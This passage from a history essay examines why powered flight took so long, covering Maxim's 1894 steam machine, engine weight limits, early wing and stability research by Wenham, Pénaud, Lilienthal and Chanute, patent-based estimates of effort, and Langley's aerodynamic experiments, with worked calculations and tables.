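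Maxim's was by far the largest. Its wings spanned 104 feet when complete, and for the trials of 1894 it had 4,000 square feet of surface. With three men, water and fuel it weighed just under 8,000 pounds. It ran on steel rails between wooden guard rails meant to hold it down once it lifted off. Afterburner's *31 July 1894*, a web article on the trial, dates the decisive run to that day.

Maxim raised the steam pressure in steps. At 150 pounds per square inch the wheels stayed on the lower rails, and at 240 the machine hovered between them and the guard rails above. For the third run he tied the machine to a gauge, which showed a thrust of more than 2,100 pounds, and released it. After about 600 feet all the upper wheels were pressing on the guard rails. At 900 feet a rear axle bent and freed the back of the machine, which tore up about 100 feet of guard rail. Maxim shut off the steam. Because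 the wheels sank straight into the turf without leaving tracks, he concluded that the machine had been completely in the air.

He inferred a lift of 10,000 pounds or more from the bent axles and the marks on the rails, because the pencils of the recording instruments had run off their drums. The inference is reasonable, since the machine plainly lifted more than its own weight. The Spectator repeated his figure within three weeks.

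Maxim's account of where the power went makes it possible to work out how good the aeroplane was. He set the wings at a slope of 1 in 8, so 10,000 pounds of lift cost 1,250 pounds of drag. Moving at 40 miles per hour against that drag takes 133 horsepower. The framework and wires took another 80, equivalent to about 750 pounds of drag. The remaining 150 went into stirring the air behind the propellers. Thus

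lift-to-drag ratio = 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5

propeller efficiency = 213 ÷ 363 = 59%

lift per horsepower = 10,000 ÷ 363 = 27.5 pounds

These figures are poor, and for drag they are worse than those of the Wrights' first glider. The machine still lifted itself because its engines were so light.

Maxim planned to steer the machine by running one propeller faster than the other, and relied on upward-sloping outer wings to keep it level. In 1892 he had recorded a ton of lift on one side and barely 100 pounds on the other in a side wind of only five miles per hour. In February 1893 the machine lifted off the rails despite its heavy iron wheels, one wheel sank into soft ground, and a gust turned the machine over. He proposed to learn the controls of a machine weighing more than three tons by making short flights from a circular track.

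According to Afterburner, Maxim gave up because he thought steam inadequate, his health was failing and the land was needed for public use. Wright thought the machine had failed because nobody could balance or steer it. (One online text of his lecture dates the trial to 1884. This is a misprint for 1894, as Wright goes on to say that nearly eight years had passed.)

### Was the engine the bottleneck?

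In 1903 an engine of roughly 15 pounds per horsepower proved light enough. Chanute had already arrived at nearly the same requirement. In the *Conclusion* to *Progress in Flying Machines*, he first estimated that an aeroplane could carry 100 pounds per horsepower and give half its weight to the motor, which allowed 50 pounds of motor per horsepower. In October 1897, after two seasons of gliding experiments, he reduced the load to 80 pounds and the motor's share to 17% in *Octave Chanute's Gliding Experiments*, an address to engineers in Chicago. That allowed about 14 pounds per horsepower, including fuel and supplies.

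By this standard, Maxim's plant of 1892 was good enough, and Mozhaysky's engines may have been good enough in 1881. Petrol engines reached the standard only around 1900. But the threshold shifts with the airframe. For the invented 660-pound machine described earlier, which needs 14.1 horsepower, the engines compare as follows:

| Power plant | Weight of 14.1 horsepower | Left for pilot, wings and everything else |
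|---|---|---|
| Marine engine of about 1886, 60 lb/hp | 846 lb | −186 lb |
| Moy, 1875, 27 lb/hp | 381 lb | 279 lb |
| Requirement of 1903, 15 lb/hp | 212 lb | 448 lb |
| Maxim, 1892, 8 lb/hp | 113 lb | 547 lb |

On a better airframe, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 and a propeller 80% efficient, the machine needs only about 9.3 horsepower. At Moy's weight per horsepower, the steam plant would weigh 250 pounds, leaving 410 for everything else. Without a condenser it would use three or four pounds of water a minute, which is manageable on a short flight. So on paper, steam engines of the mid-1870s could have flown a good enough aeroplane for a few minutes, but nobody in the 1870s could build that airframe. Moy's figure also comes from a plant of only 3 horsepower, which he used in a 120-pound machine without a pilot. The machine rose about six inches while tethered to a circular track at the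 Crystal Palace.

The engine was a limit before about 1890, and Maxim's history supports this. He began designing a helicopter in the early 1870s but gave it up because every engine he considered was too heavy. He seriously considered building an aeroplane only in 1889, after seeing thin, strong French tubes that made a light boiler possible. Marginal Revolution's date for the earliest feasible powered flight, the late 1880s, fits this evidence well.

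However, engines had stayed heavy partly because few engineers had tried to make them lighter. Ships and locomotives did not need engines of 10 pounds per horsepower. Chanute observed in 1897 that Maxim, Lawrence Hargrave in Sydney, Samuel Langley in Washington and Lilienthal had all taken up flight in about 1888. Within a few years, the first three had each built a steam plant of between 7 and 11 pounds per horsepower. If people with similar skill and money had started in 1870, the light steam engine would probably have arrived sooner, although they would have needed comparable tubes.

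After 1890 the lack of a light enough engine is a much weaker explanation for the delay. Maxim had more than enough power even for an aeroplane with a lift-to-drag ratio of 5, and Ader had at least enough for a hop, but neither could control his machine. Chanute changed his mind as engines improved. In 1894 he accepted that the motor had rightly seemed the hardest problem, but he now thought the hardest was equilibrium, the lack of which had caused almost every failure he had studied. In 1897 he called the motor problem "nearly solved".

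This also counts against Vivian's suggestion about Stringfellow. A petrol engine in the 1840s would have given Stringfellow enough thrust, but not a stiff wing or a pilot who knew how to balance. Maxim had enough thrust in 1894, but his machine travelled only about 1,000 feet along a railway.

Vivian argues more convincingly in another chapter, *The Vertical Type*, that a steam plant needs too much attention to suit an aircraft even if its weight is acceptable. Cost mattered too. Maxim had spent about $45,000 by May 1891, three years before the decisive run. In 1897 Chanute still complained of the "eccentricities" of petroleum engines, but by 1901 the light ones weighed 12.5 to 15 pounds per horsepower and needed no boiler, condenser or stoker. From then on, an experimenter without a fortune could reasonably hope to get an engine light enough to fly.

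## Stability, wings and gliding, 1866–1899

While some inventors tried to make engines lighter, others studied wings and balance, usually for far less money. By 1899 they knew that a good wing is long, narrow and arched. They had also made a model that steadied itself in pitch, and people had glided a few thousand times. Two of the best-known glider pilots had died from crashes.

### Long, narrow wings

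Francis Wenham, an English marine engineer, spent nine months on the Nile and noticed that the swiftest birds had long, narrow wings. He tried to explain why in *On Aerial Locomotion*, a paper he read to the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain in June 1866. He imagined a surface ten feet by two carrying 20 pounds, about the proportions of a pelican. Falling flat, it would sink at 1,320 feet per minute. He reckoned that if it also moved forward at 30 miles per hour with its long side in front, it would sink at only about 88 feet per minute, or one foot for every thirty it traveled.

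In modern terms, a wing stays up by pushing air down:

lift = mass of air pushed down each second × downward speed given to it

power spent on lift = ½ × mass of air each second × (downward speed)²

Pushing twice as much air at half the speed gives the same lift for half the power, and a long wing meets more air than a short one of the same area. Wenham was therefore right that wings should be long and narrow, though his figures were rough. He described a layer of air less than an inch thick, which would support about a tenth of a pound at his speeds, but a real wing moves a much deeper layer.

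To carry a man, wings of this pattern would have to be 60 feet across and 4 feet wide, and Wenham saw that their spars would be too heavy. He therefore divided the long wing into strips and stacked them. One November evening, after dark, he took a frame with five strips of linen, each 16 feet long and 15 inches wide, into a wet meadow. He got into it during a lull, and then a gust carried him some distance off the ground before the machine fell sideways and broke. His next version had a better frame but no means of righting itself.

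In 1871 the society commissioned the first wind tunnel, to measure the forces on a tilted surface. *Winds of change*, Riddle's history of wind tunnels, puts its cost at about £25. A steam-driven fan blew air through a wooden trunk, 12 feet long and 18 inches square, at a plate on a balance arm, and two observers read the lift and drag from spring scales. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that the airstream was too unsteady for reliable measurements.

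The 1872 report of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain records Wenham as saying that lift was nearly five times drag at 15 degrees, the smallest angle tested. If the air pushes at right angles to a flat plate, the ratio at that angle is 1 ÷ tan 15°, or 3.7, so his figure was probably too high. The chairman thought that a plate's shape made no measurable difference, while another member, Charles Brooke, reported that a long, narrow plate did better. Still, according to Riddle, Thomas Moy told the society in 1874 that the wind tunnel tests had shown more lift at small angles than any existing theory predicted. Cayley had found the same in 1804, but his measurements were still unpublished in his notebook.

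Horatio Phillips built a better wind tunnel in 1884 and found that arched surfaces lifted much more than flat ones. Arched surfaces were also harder to balance because of the way their centre of pressure moves.

### Pénaud's tail

Alphonse Pénaud, a young Frenchman, built a model aeroplane that was stable in pitch. In August 1871 he flew it in the Tuileries garden in Paris before members of the French Society of Aerial Navigation. The November 1892 part of *Aeroplanes* records a flight of 131 feet in 11 seconds. Twisted rubber drove the model's 8-inch propeller, and its wing measured 18 inches by 4. The wing tips bent upward to resist rolling, as in Cayley's dihedral. A small tail behind the wing, set at an angle about 8 degrees lower than the wing's, kept the model steady in pitch.

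The tail works because a change in pitch alters its force, which acts a long way from the centre of gravity. In an invented example, the wing's lift acts 1 inch behind the centre of gravity and so tends to push the nose down. The tail has a quarter of the wing's area and sits 12 inches behind the centre of gravity. In level flight it meets the air at a negative angle, so the air pushes it down, which raises the nose. If force is proportional to area times angle, the turning effects in arbitrary units are:

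| Attitude | Wing angle | Tail angle | Wing, nose-down | Tail, nose-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 6° | −2° | 6 | 6 | Balance |
| Gust raises nose 1° | 7° | −1° | 7 | 3 | Nose drops |
| Gust lowers nose 1° | 5° | −3° | 5 | 9 | Nose rises |

The example leaves out the movement of the wing's centre of pressure and the wing's effect on the air reaching the tail. Both weaken the correction, so a real tail must be large enough to overcome them. The model also tended to overshoot. It dipped, gained speed, rose and slowed again, on a path one observer compared to a sparrow's.

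Pénaud devised the arrangement without knowing Cayley's work, and Culick credits him with the first explanation of how such a tail gives stability in pitch. In 1876 he and a mechanic, Paul Gauchot, patented a two-seat aeroplane that would weigh 2,640 pounds and fly at 60 miles per hour. A single lever worked the rudders for pitch and yaw, but only the shape of the wing limited roll. Pénaud admitted that he knew of no engine light enough. He could not raise the money to build the machine, and died in 1880, aged 30 or younger.

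Chanute doubted that the full-size aeroplane would have balanced as well as the toy. The toy had 15 square feet of wing per pound of weight, while the aeroplane was designed with about a quarter of a square foot, so it would have had to fly much faster. French experimenters also objected that the tail of a large machine would act too slowly to prevent an accident, but they could not test this without building one.

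### Boulton's vanes

Matthew Boulton, a scholar whose grandfather had been James Watt's business partner, had already taken out an English patent in 1868 for a way to control roll. He proposed a pivoting vane on each side of the machine. When one side dropped, its vane would tilt to push it up, while the other vane tilted the opposite way. Pilots now call such surfaces ailerons. In 1870 Richard Harte patented hinged flaps at the rear of the wings, which the steersman worked with a lever. Harte wanted them mainly to stop the propeller from twisting the machine round, but he saw that they could also turn it.

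Boulton's patent allowed for control by hand, but its drawings, reproduced in Flight's *Two Interesting Patents* (1911), show a hanging weight that pulls on cords when the machine tilts. This would have worked badly. If the machine is propped up at a tilt on the ground, the weight hangs vertically, at an angle to the wings. In the air, the tilted lift pulls the machine and the weight sideways together, so at first the weight hangs almost square to the wings, as it would in level flight. Flying the device would probably have revealed this problem, but nobody flew it.

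Smithsonian magazine's *Oldies and Oddities* quotes Gibbs-Smith's view that Boulton's invention was remarkable and "immediately lost sight of". Gibbs-Smith also believed that aviation would have developed very differently if people had noticed it, which seems doubtful for the 1870s. Boulton's avoidance of publicity contributed to the neglect, but inventors also had no practical use for ailerons until they had a machine that stayed up long enough to roll. Harte's flaps, which used a hand lever instead of a pendulum, were forgotten just as completely.

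### Lilienthal learns to glide

Otto Lilienthal began by testing flat and arched surfaces with his brother Gustav, on whirling arms and in natural wind. He published the results in 1889 in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Culick calls them the first systematic lift and drag data for a variety of wing shapes. The Wrights later used his table for a wing with a camber of 1 in 12, which gave the air force at each angle of attack as a fraction of the force on a flat surface perpendicular to the wind.

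Wright calculated from the table that 165 square feet of wing at 3 degrees would support the brothers' 1900 glider in a wind of about 21 miles per hour. The glider weighed about 197 pounds with a pilot, so each square foot had to carry 1.2 pounds. By Smeaton's figure, the same wind would exert about 2.15 pounds per square foot on a flat surface facing it squarely. The table therefore implied that an arched wing lying almost edge-on to the wind would get more than half of that force, while the simple sine rule would give only 5 per cent. The Wrights got much less lift than they expected from the table, and did not find out why until 1901.

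Lilienthal began gliding in 1891. His standard glider of 1893 weighed about 20 kilograms and had a span of 6.7 metres, according to the German Aerospace Center's note *Replica of the first Lilienthal glider*. He sold at least nine of them. He took off by running down a hill into the wind, and hung from the wing by his arms.

Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, which is consistent with some 2,000 glides of about nine seconds each. Wright thought it remarkable that Lilienthal had learned so much in so little time, and said that nobody would consider a cyclist safe in city traffic after five hours' practice in ten-second stretches.

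### Why weight shifting has a limit

Lilienthal steered by swinging his legs and body. If a gust lifted the left wing, he swung to the left so that his weight pulled it down again. To stop the roll, the turning effect of his weight had to match that of the extra lift:

distance the pilot must shift = extra lift × its distance from the centre ÷ pilot's weight

Suppose an 80-kilogram pilot flies a glider with the same span as Lilienthal's. The total mass is 100 kilograms, and each wing's lift acts two fifths of the way out to the tip. The same pilot then tries to balance the 300-kilogram powered machine from the earlier example, which has a span of 12 metres.

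| Extra lift on one wing | Shift needed in the glider | Shift needed in the powered machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 cm | 45 cm |
| 25% | 21 cm | 1.1 m |

Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so air moving only 5 per cent faster over one wing gives that wing 10 per cent more lift. A man hanging by his arms can move his body's centre of gravity by perhaps 20 centimetres, which is enough to balance a small glider in moderate air but far too little for a machine large enough to carry an engine. Hanging this way is also tiring. Raffel, an aerodynamicist who has flown a replica of the 1893 glider, explains that in steady flight the pilot had to hold his legs out horizontally while supporting himself with his hands and arms.

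Lilienthal knew about this limit. In 1895 he built biplanes, which gave him more wing area without more span. In August of that year he wrote to Alois Wolfmüller, a Munich engineer, that shifting the body would be too weak to control large wings in wind, and that the simplest remedy was to rotate the wings about their long axes. He tried a lever, worked by his hips, that pulled on the bracing wires to twist the wings. He also tried small control surfaces on the wings. He left these experiments out of his articles and lectures.

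On 9 August 1896 Lilienthal crashed in his standard glider, and he died the next day. Helmholtz's *Project Lilienthal*, an account from a German research association, attributes the crash to a rising bubble of warm air that pitched the nose up until the wing stalled. Witnesses saw him throw his legs and upper body forward, which was the correct response, but he could not get the nose down in time.

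Wright suggested in 1901 that a structural failure might have caused Lilienthal's crash, but later tests favour the gust. *Wind Tunnel Testing of Otto Lilienthal's Production Aircraft from 1893* (Wienke, Raffel and Dillmann, 2021) describes measurements made on a full-size replica to settle whether the design was stable. DLR's *Lilienthal's biplane glider passed its flow test in the wind tunnel* (2016) reports that these tests ruled out a design flaw. *Flight-Testing Stability and Controllability of Otto Lilienthal's Monoplane Design from 1893* (Raffel, Wienke and Dillmann, 2019) reports that a replica has also flown successfully. According to the science news service idw, it is stable about all three axes and safe for low glides of 50 to 100 metres, but Raffel advises against turns, greater heights and rough weather.

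Culick gives the better explanation of the crash, which is that Lilienthal's method of control failed the first time he really needed strong control in pitch. His glider's stability did not save him either. Helmholtz calls the crash pilot error because Lilienthal should not have flown in those conditions, but a practical aircraft has to survive an ordinary summer thermal.

### Pilcher, Chanute and Montgomery

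Percy Pilcher corresponded with Lilienthal, built similar gliders in Britain from 1895 and, like him, steered them by shifting his body. On 30 September 1899 he was demonstrating one to members of the Aeronautical Society when it broke in the air, and he died two days later. He crashed because the glider's structure was too weak, a problem that better control would not have solved. He had also built a powered triplane, but it never flew.

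Chanute was a bridge expert in his sixties when he took up gliding. He had first collected accounts of other people's attempts in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), a book made from 27 articles that began to appear in October 1891, according to The Public Paperfolding History Project. The book gave newcomers, including the Wrights, a record of what had already failed. In 1896 he took younger men, among them Augustus Herring and William Avery, to Lake Michigan's sand dunes to test gliders.

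Their most successful machine had two wings, one above the other, with 143 square feet of surface. Chanute joined them with upright posts and diagonal wires, as in a bridge truss. Air pushing up on the wings squeezes the upper one along its length and stretches the lower one, while the wires keep the frame from leaning out of shape. The two light wings act as a single deep beam. This solved the weight problem that had made Wenham's long spar fail, and the Wrights adopted the design. At Herring's suggestion, a spring let the tail give slightly in gusts. The glider made more than 700 glides without an accident, descending one foot for every six or seven it travelled forward, which implies a lift-to-drag ratio of 6 to 7.

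In another of Chanute's gliders, the wing tips folded slightly backward when a gust struck, which partly cancelled the movement of the centre of pressure. The pilot still shifted his body, but only a little. Wright considered both machines much more manageable than Lilienthal's.

John Montgomery, in California, went further towards control but had less influence. By his own later account, he glided about 600 feet near San Diego in 1884, then added hinged flaps to his next glider. Springs let the flaps give in gusts, and cables let the pilot move them. But Chanute recorded that this glider and the one after it produced too little lift, so the flaps were hardly tested. Culick says Montgomery experimented with twisting the wings during the 1890s, though other accounts date these experiments to 1903 or later. Montgomery published little about this work at the time, and according to Smithsonian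 magazine, neither he nor the other early proponents of wing twisting achieved active control with it.

### A machine that balances itself

Chanute had seen that soaring birds constantly balance themselves with small movements, but he wanted a machine that would balance itself without the pilot. After studying other people's attempts, he decided that equilibrium was the first problem to solve, and that it would be premature to put a motor in a full-sized machine before it was automatically stable in every kind of wind. He therefore started the glider trials of 1896.

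Most experimenters wanted a machine that would keep itself upright, and they had some reason to. The free-flying machines that had worked best were models, which have to balance themselves. Gusts also seemed too quick for a person to counter. Wright remarked that anyone who tried to follow the centre of pressure with his body would have to be "very active indeed". Practice was dangerous too, so a self-righting machine looked like the safe way to begin. Inventors who expected the machine to balance itself could treat piloting as a matter of steering, like driving a carriage or a boat, and leave it until the engine was running.

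Gibbs-Smith called the inventors who thought this way "chauffeurs", because they wanted to drive a machine off the ground, and contrasted them with "airmen", who wanted to learn to fly before adding an engine. *The aileron's the thing*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, contrasts Maxim and Lilienthal in the same way. Wright credited Lilienthal with seeing that "balancing was the first instead of the last of the great problems".

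The distinction is useful, but Chanute and Lilienthal don't fit it neatly. Chanute put gliding before engines, as an airman would, yet he hoped to make the pilot's skill unnecessary. Lilienthal relied on skill, but his glider was already stable. The most important difference between experimenters was whether they practised in the air, because flying exposed faults that test runs along a railway could not.

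Whether inventors neglected control or had no means of studying it depends on the date. Culick argues that most of the Wrights' predecessors never got far enough to need control. That explains why they had no use for Boulton's patent, but not why they had nothing to fly, since a glider needs wood, cloth and wire but no engine. Cayley had lifted a boy in 1849, and the replica flown in 1973 shows that a design he published in 1852 could carry a man. Lilienthal's measurements made better wings possible, but short glides were possible without them. For about forty years very few people tried gliding, partly because it could be fatal and partly because an unpowered machine seemed unlikely to lead to anything useful.

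Once someone practised gliding regularly, the need for control soon became obvious. Lilienthal made his first glides in 1891 and was trying to twist his wings by 1895. An equally persistent glider pilot in the 1850s would probably have discovered the same problem within a few years, but even with a good solution, powered flight would have had to wait until about 1890 for a light enough engine.

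## How much work went into flight, 1800–1910

A century passed between Cayley's disc and the Wrights' first flights, but for most of that time very few people worked on flight, and hardly any of them full time. Nobody recorded their hours, so the best evidence of how much work they did is their patents and publications, which Peter Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has been collecting for years.

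### Fourteen thousand patents

Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, describes about 14,000 patents from some 20 countries. France, the United States, Britain and Germany granted more than four fifths of them. Most of the records come from the European Patent Office. Meyer and two assistants added patents from lists printed at the time, then searched for aeronautical terms and for other patents by anyone who had already filed one. They had to search widely because patent offices classified flight differently. The German office put Lilienthal's glider under "Sport", the Hungarian office put aircraft under railways, and the French office put gliders with ships.

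Up to 1905, filings for flight patents in each of the four main countries grew by 5–7% a year. Patents of all kinds grew at about the same rate, so flight was not taking up a larger share of inventors' efforts. After public flights around 1906, annual filings jumped, more than quadrupling between 1907 and 1910.

| Period | Patents in Meyer's sample (at least) | Per year | Repeat filings | Filed by a firm | Engineers among newcomers |
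|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–99 | 850 | 43 | 45% | 1.3% | 32% |
| 1900–05 | 690 | 115 | 41% | 1.8% | 32% |
| 1906–10 | 4,250 | 850 | 39% | 4.5% | 46% |
| 1911–14 | 3,650 | 913 | 42% | 8.0% | 41% |

With the war years included, only about 13% of the sampled patents date from before 1906. The total of 14,000 therefore mostly reflects the rush that followed the aeroplane. Most people who joined that rush in 1908–10 seem to have filed one patent, perhaps in several countries, and then left the field.

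Repeat filings are patents for an invention the inventor had already patented elsewhere, or additions to an earlier patent. Without them, the samples up to 1905 contain about 875 distinct inventions, or 34 a year across the whole industrial world.

Over half of the patents before 1900 were for lighter-than-air craft. In the 1880s fewer than a fifth were for fixed-wing designs, and that share passed half only after 1908. Inventors had good reason to prefer balloons, which already flew. A French army airship had reached 14 miles per hour by 1885, when no aeroplane had managed more than a hop. If a fifth of the distinct inventions of 1880–99 had fixed wings, there were about 93 fixed-wing inventions in those twenty years, or fewer than five a year.

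Meyer also counted publications, mainly from a bibliography that the Smithsonian librarian Paul Brockett published in 1910. The number of publications grew at a similar pace to the number of patents, which is some evidence that the growth was not just a fashion for patenting. However, Brockett's bibliography also covers balloons.

### What a patent count misses

The largest omission is engines, since Meyer rarely includes engine patents unless they mention flight. Including them all would overstate the work on flight, because most of the people who improved petrol engines wanted to sell cars.

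Some of the best experimenters also refused to patent their work. Lawrence Hargrave had built 18 flying models by 1893, and Chanute reported that Hargrave patented none of them and published full accounts so that others could use his results. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian who flew airships in Paris, did not patent his aeronautical inventions either. Other work was secret. In 1893 the French army was hiding the details of a new airship engine, and Lilienthal never published his attempts to twist his wings.

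Patents are also a poor measure of the work behind them. The French and British offices registered inventions without a careful technical examination, while the German and American offices examined each one. Even so, the American office granted Eugene Falconnet of Nashville five patents for an airship within eight days in February 1885. Lilienthal's thousands of glides led to one American patent, which counts the same in the statistics as an 1889 patent for a flying machine with feathers.

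### Half the work in about twelve years

The growth rate is still useful, because it shows how unevenly the work was spread over the century. At 6% a year,

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.06 = 0.693 ÷ 0.0583 = 11.9 years

When activity doubles every 12 years, each 12-year period contains about as much work as all the years before it. So if effort grew as fast as patents, half of all the work done before 1903 came after about the start of 1891. With growth of 5% a year, the halfway date is late 1888, and with 7% it is late 1892.

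Meyer's growth figures are based on patents from 1880 onwards, so any figure for earlier years is an extrapolation. One check is the aviation historian Simine Short's list of American patents. It has 203 numbered patents up to the end of 1902, about one in 3,500 of all the patents the United States had issued since numbering began in 1836.

| Share of pre-1903 work done before the start of | 5% growth | 6% growth | 7% growth | Short's American patents |
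|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1866 | 16% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 1880 | 33% | 26% | 21% | 30% |
| 1890 | 53% | 47% | 41% | 62% |

The number of American patents rose from 39 in the 1870s to 65 in the 1880s, then fell to 49 in the 1890s. The halfway point came in April 1886. The fall suggests that patents are an imperfect measure of useful effort, because Lilienthal, Chanute and Maxim did their most important experiments in the 1890s.

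Meyer's own samples, however, suggest a later halfway date. They show patents rising from 43 a year in 1880–99 to 115 a year in 1900–05, which fits annual growth of about 9% better than 6% and would move the halfway date to about 1895. But patents from before 1890 are harder to find online, so some of that growth probably comes from gaps in the early records. The halfway date is therefore uncertain by nearly a decade. On all of these figures, at least two thirds of the work before 1903 came after 1880, so the wait is much less drawn out when measured in effort than in years.

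### A guinea a year

Six men founded the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain at the Duke of Argyll's London house on 12 January 1866. According to *Advancement in Aeronautics* (1966), the three who did most for it were James Glaisher, an astronomer and meteorologist; Wenham, the marine engineer; and Frederick Brearey, an enthusiast with no scientific or engineering training. The society had 65 members by the end of its first year, according to John Osborne's short account for Dickinson College.

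Interest in the Aeronautical Society soon flagged. During the second year Brearey wrote to 68 people who seemed likely to be interested, but none was. Only he and Wenham came to the December council meeting. *The Royal Aeronautical Society The First Fifty Years* adds that few scientists or engineers could be persuaded to believe in heavier-than-air flight. Membership reached 100 in 1876, according to *Aeronautical Society of Great Britain* on Grace's Guide.

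Brearey was the unpaid secretary of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain for nearly thirty years and copied out its letters by hand. His obituary in the society's journal, *The Late Mr. F. W. Brearey* (1897), reports that inventors from all over the world wrote to ask for money. The society had almost none to give. Its 1872 report lists the subscription as one guinea (£1 1s), so 100 members would have brought in £105 a year. After Brearey died in 1896, a few members had to save the society "from extinction", according to *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow, 1860-1937*.

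The French had their own society and, from 1868, a monthly journal, *L'Aéronaute*. A German society followed in Berlin in 1881. Enthusiasts also met at international congresses, and more than 100 people attended the one in Paris in 1889. Chanute was there and found "utter disagreement and confusion" about mechanical flight (Short, *Flight is Not Improbable*, 2015).

These groups exchanged designs freely. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares them to programmers who share their code, and argues that experimenters treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900 as publications rather than property. *The role of patents in the history of aviation* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2018) similarly argues that inventors who did patent mostly wanted a reputation or a way to share their work, and that pioneers such as Wenham and Hargrave did not expect to make money.

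Shared results reached few people, which limited how much work they could save. The publisher of Chanute's *Progress in Flying Machines* printed about 500 sets of pages, had 200 copies bound in 1894, and did not bind the rest until 1899. Chanute wrote in the preface that he wanted to stop experimenters from wasting effort on devices that had already failed. Any count of the work therefore includes some repeated effort, though nobody has measured how much.

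Most experimenters paid for their own work. Chanute said in *Opening Address*, his speech to the 1893 Chicago congress, that the three or four leading experimenters all did so, and he advised others not to take investors' money unless the investors understood that they might lose it. Maxim was by far the biggest spender. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn’t Invent the Airplane* says he had spent £20,000 by 1894, equal to 190 years of subscriptions from 100 society members. Governments rarely funded aeroplanes, though the French War Ministry supported Ader and the US government gave Langley a grant in 1898.

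### "Cranks"

Chanute also told the Chicago congress that people generally regarded students of flight as "cranks". His own career is the best-documented example of how this reputation could affect them. Short writes that the subject was taboo while Chanute was a railway engineer, and that he kept his interest private to protect his career and his family's standing. When he began looking for collaborators, around 1889, he wrote to Robert Thurston, an eminent mechanical engineer and an old friend, "I trust you will not think me a lunatic". Thurston invited him to lecture at Cornell University in 1890. Albert Zahm, a student there, remembered him as apologetic and hesitant. *Scientific American* then turned down the text of the lecture, and a railway journal published it.

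But Chanute gave a different reason for his long silence. In *Experiments in Flying* (1900), a magazine article, he wrote that he had tied up his notes on flight in 1874 because they were interfering with his regular duties, and had not untied them for fourteen years. He did not drop the subject entirely in those years, however. Short found that he wrote manuscripts on mechanical flight in 1878 and 1882 but published neither, and in 1880 he told the American Society of Civil Engineers that some of those present might live to see people fly.

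It is also unclear how many other engineers stayed away because of ridicule. Chanute said in 1893 that many competent men had been put off, but he blamed the mechanical difficulties, which had left the problem mostly to "the more imaginative and ill informed inventors". By Meyer's count, engineers made up nearly a third of the 1880–99 newcomers whose occupations are known. The others in the data include dentists, jewellers, farmers and clergymen. These figures leave out anyone who avoided the field. They also cover only people who patented, published or appeared in print, which an engineer worried about his reputation would have been less likely to do.

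The stigma seems to have eased. In 1900 Chanute thought that investigating flight had stopped being "proof of lunacy" by the time he went back to his notes in 1888. But he was still nervous at Cornell in 1890, which suggests that the change was slower, at least among the people whose opinion mattered to him.

### Compared with a professional field

Before 1906, flight had almost none of the salaried staff, laboratories and students planning a career that a modern research field has. Fewer than 2% of the patents in Meyer's samples up to 1905 had a firm as an applicant, and the term "aeronautical engineer" first appeared on a patent in 1909. Lilienthal glided mostly on Sundays. In 1900, Chanute had not been able to experiment for two years because his wood-preserving business took up all his time.

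However, invention in general was less professional then. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a study of 1.6 million American patents, finds that teams and engineers began rapidly replacing individual craftsmen only in the early 1920s. Flight differed from other fields of its day because its inventors had nothing to sell. Inventors in railways or mining could generally expect to put a patent to commercial use within a year, according to Meyer. An inventor of flying machines had no such income, and had to stop when his savings or free time ran out.

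Estimating the total effort in person-years (one person working full-time for a year) requires knowing how many people worked on flight, how long each kept at it, and how much of their time they gave. Only the number of people can be estimated, and only roughly. Meyer's samples include at least 270 people who entered the field between 1880 and 1905, but they omit anyone who neither patented nor appeared in print, and many of the people they include worked on balloons.

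The total varies widely with the guesses for the other two quantities, the share of their time people gave and the number of years they gave it. If 270 people each gave 5% of their time for five years, they did about 70 person-years of work. If the true number was 1,000, and each gave a quarter of their time for fifteen years, the total was 3,750. A laboratory with 70 full-time staff would take a year to do the first amount and more than fifty years to do the second. Neither total includes the work of the mechanics who built Maxim's engines or the car makers' work on petrol engines.

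## Langley's Aerodrome, 1887–1903

Samuel Langley had a staff, a workshop and, from 1898, a government grant, resources that few other experimenters could match. He was a largely self-taught astronomer who had made his name by measuring the Sun's heat. In 1886 he heard an amateur, Israel Lancaster, tell a scientific meeting in Buffalo about models that soared like birds. Most of the audience scoffed, but Langley decided to find out how much power it takes to hold up a weight in moving air. In 1887 he became head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, where he worked on flight until the end of 1903.

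### "Langley's law"

Langley began with a whirling arm at his old observatory near Pittsburgh. A 10-horsepower steam engine turned its two 30-foot arms, whose tips reached a top speed of about 70 miles per hour. He mounted flat plates on it at various angles and recorded the speed at which each plate just carried its own weight, and the drag at that speed. He reported the results in *Experiments in Aerodynamics* (1891; second edition 1902).

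Like Cayley, Langley took the drag of a flat plate in level flight to be its weight times the tangent of the angle of attack. At small angles, lift is roughly proportional to the angle times the square of the speed. A plate that doubles its speed can therefore fly at a quarter of the angle. Its drag falls to a quarter, so the power it needs, which is drag times speed, falls by half. Langley concluded that faster flight takes less power, up to some distant limit his experiments had not reached. One plate, measuring 30 by 4.8 inches and weighing 1.1 pounds, needed 1/200 of a horsepower at 45 miles per hour. At that rate one horsepower would carry more than 200 pounds, and he thought an engine and boiler of that power could weigh less than 20 pounds.

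These figures imply a lift-to-drag ratio of about 26, while Chanute's best glider reached 6 or 7. The plate's ratio was so high because Langley counted only the drag that comes with lift. He treated the friction of the air as negligible, and his power figures leave out the resistance of the plates' square-cut edges. An aeroplane also has a body, a pilot, struts and wires, and their drag grows with the square of speed. *The Plane In The Air Continued*, a chapter from an early book on aeroplanes, makes this objection and adds that the Wrights saw that any saving from flying faster would soon reach a limit.

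The hypothetical 300 kg machine from the first section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose half of its 490 newtons of drag at 15 metres per second comes from producing lift and half from everything else.

| Speed | Power, counting only drag from lift | Power, counting all drag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 5.5 kW | 6.6 kW |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 3.7 kW | 7.4 kW |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 2.8 kW | 11.5 kW |
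| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 1.8 kW | 31.2 kW |

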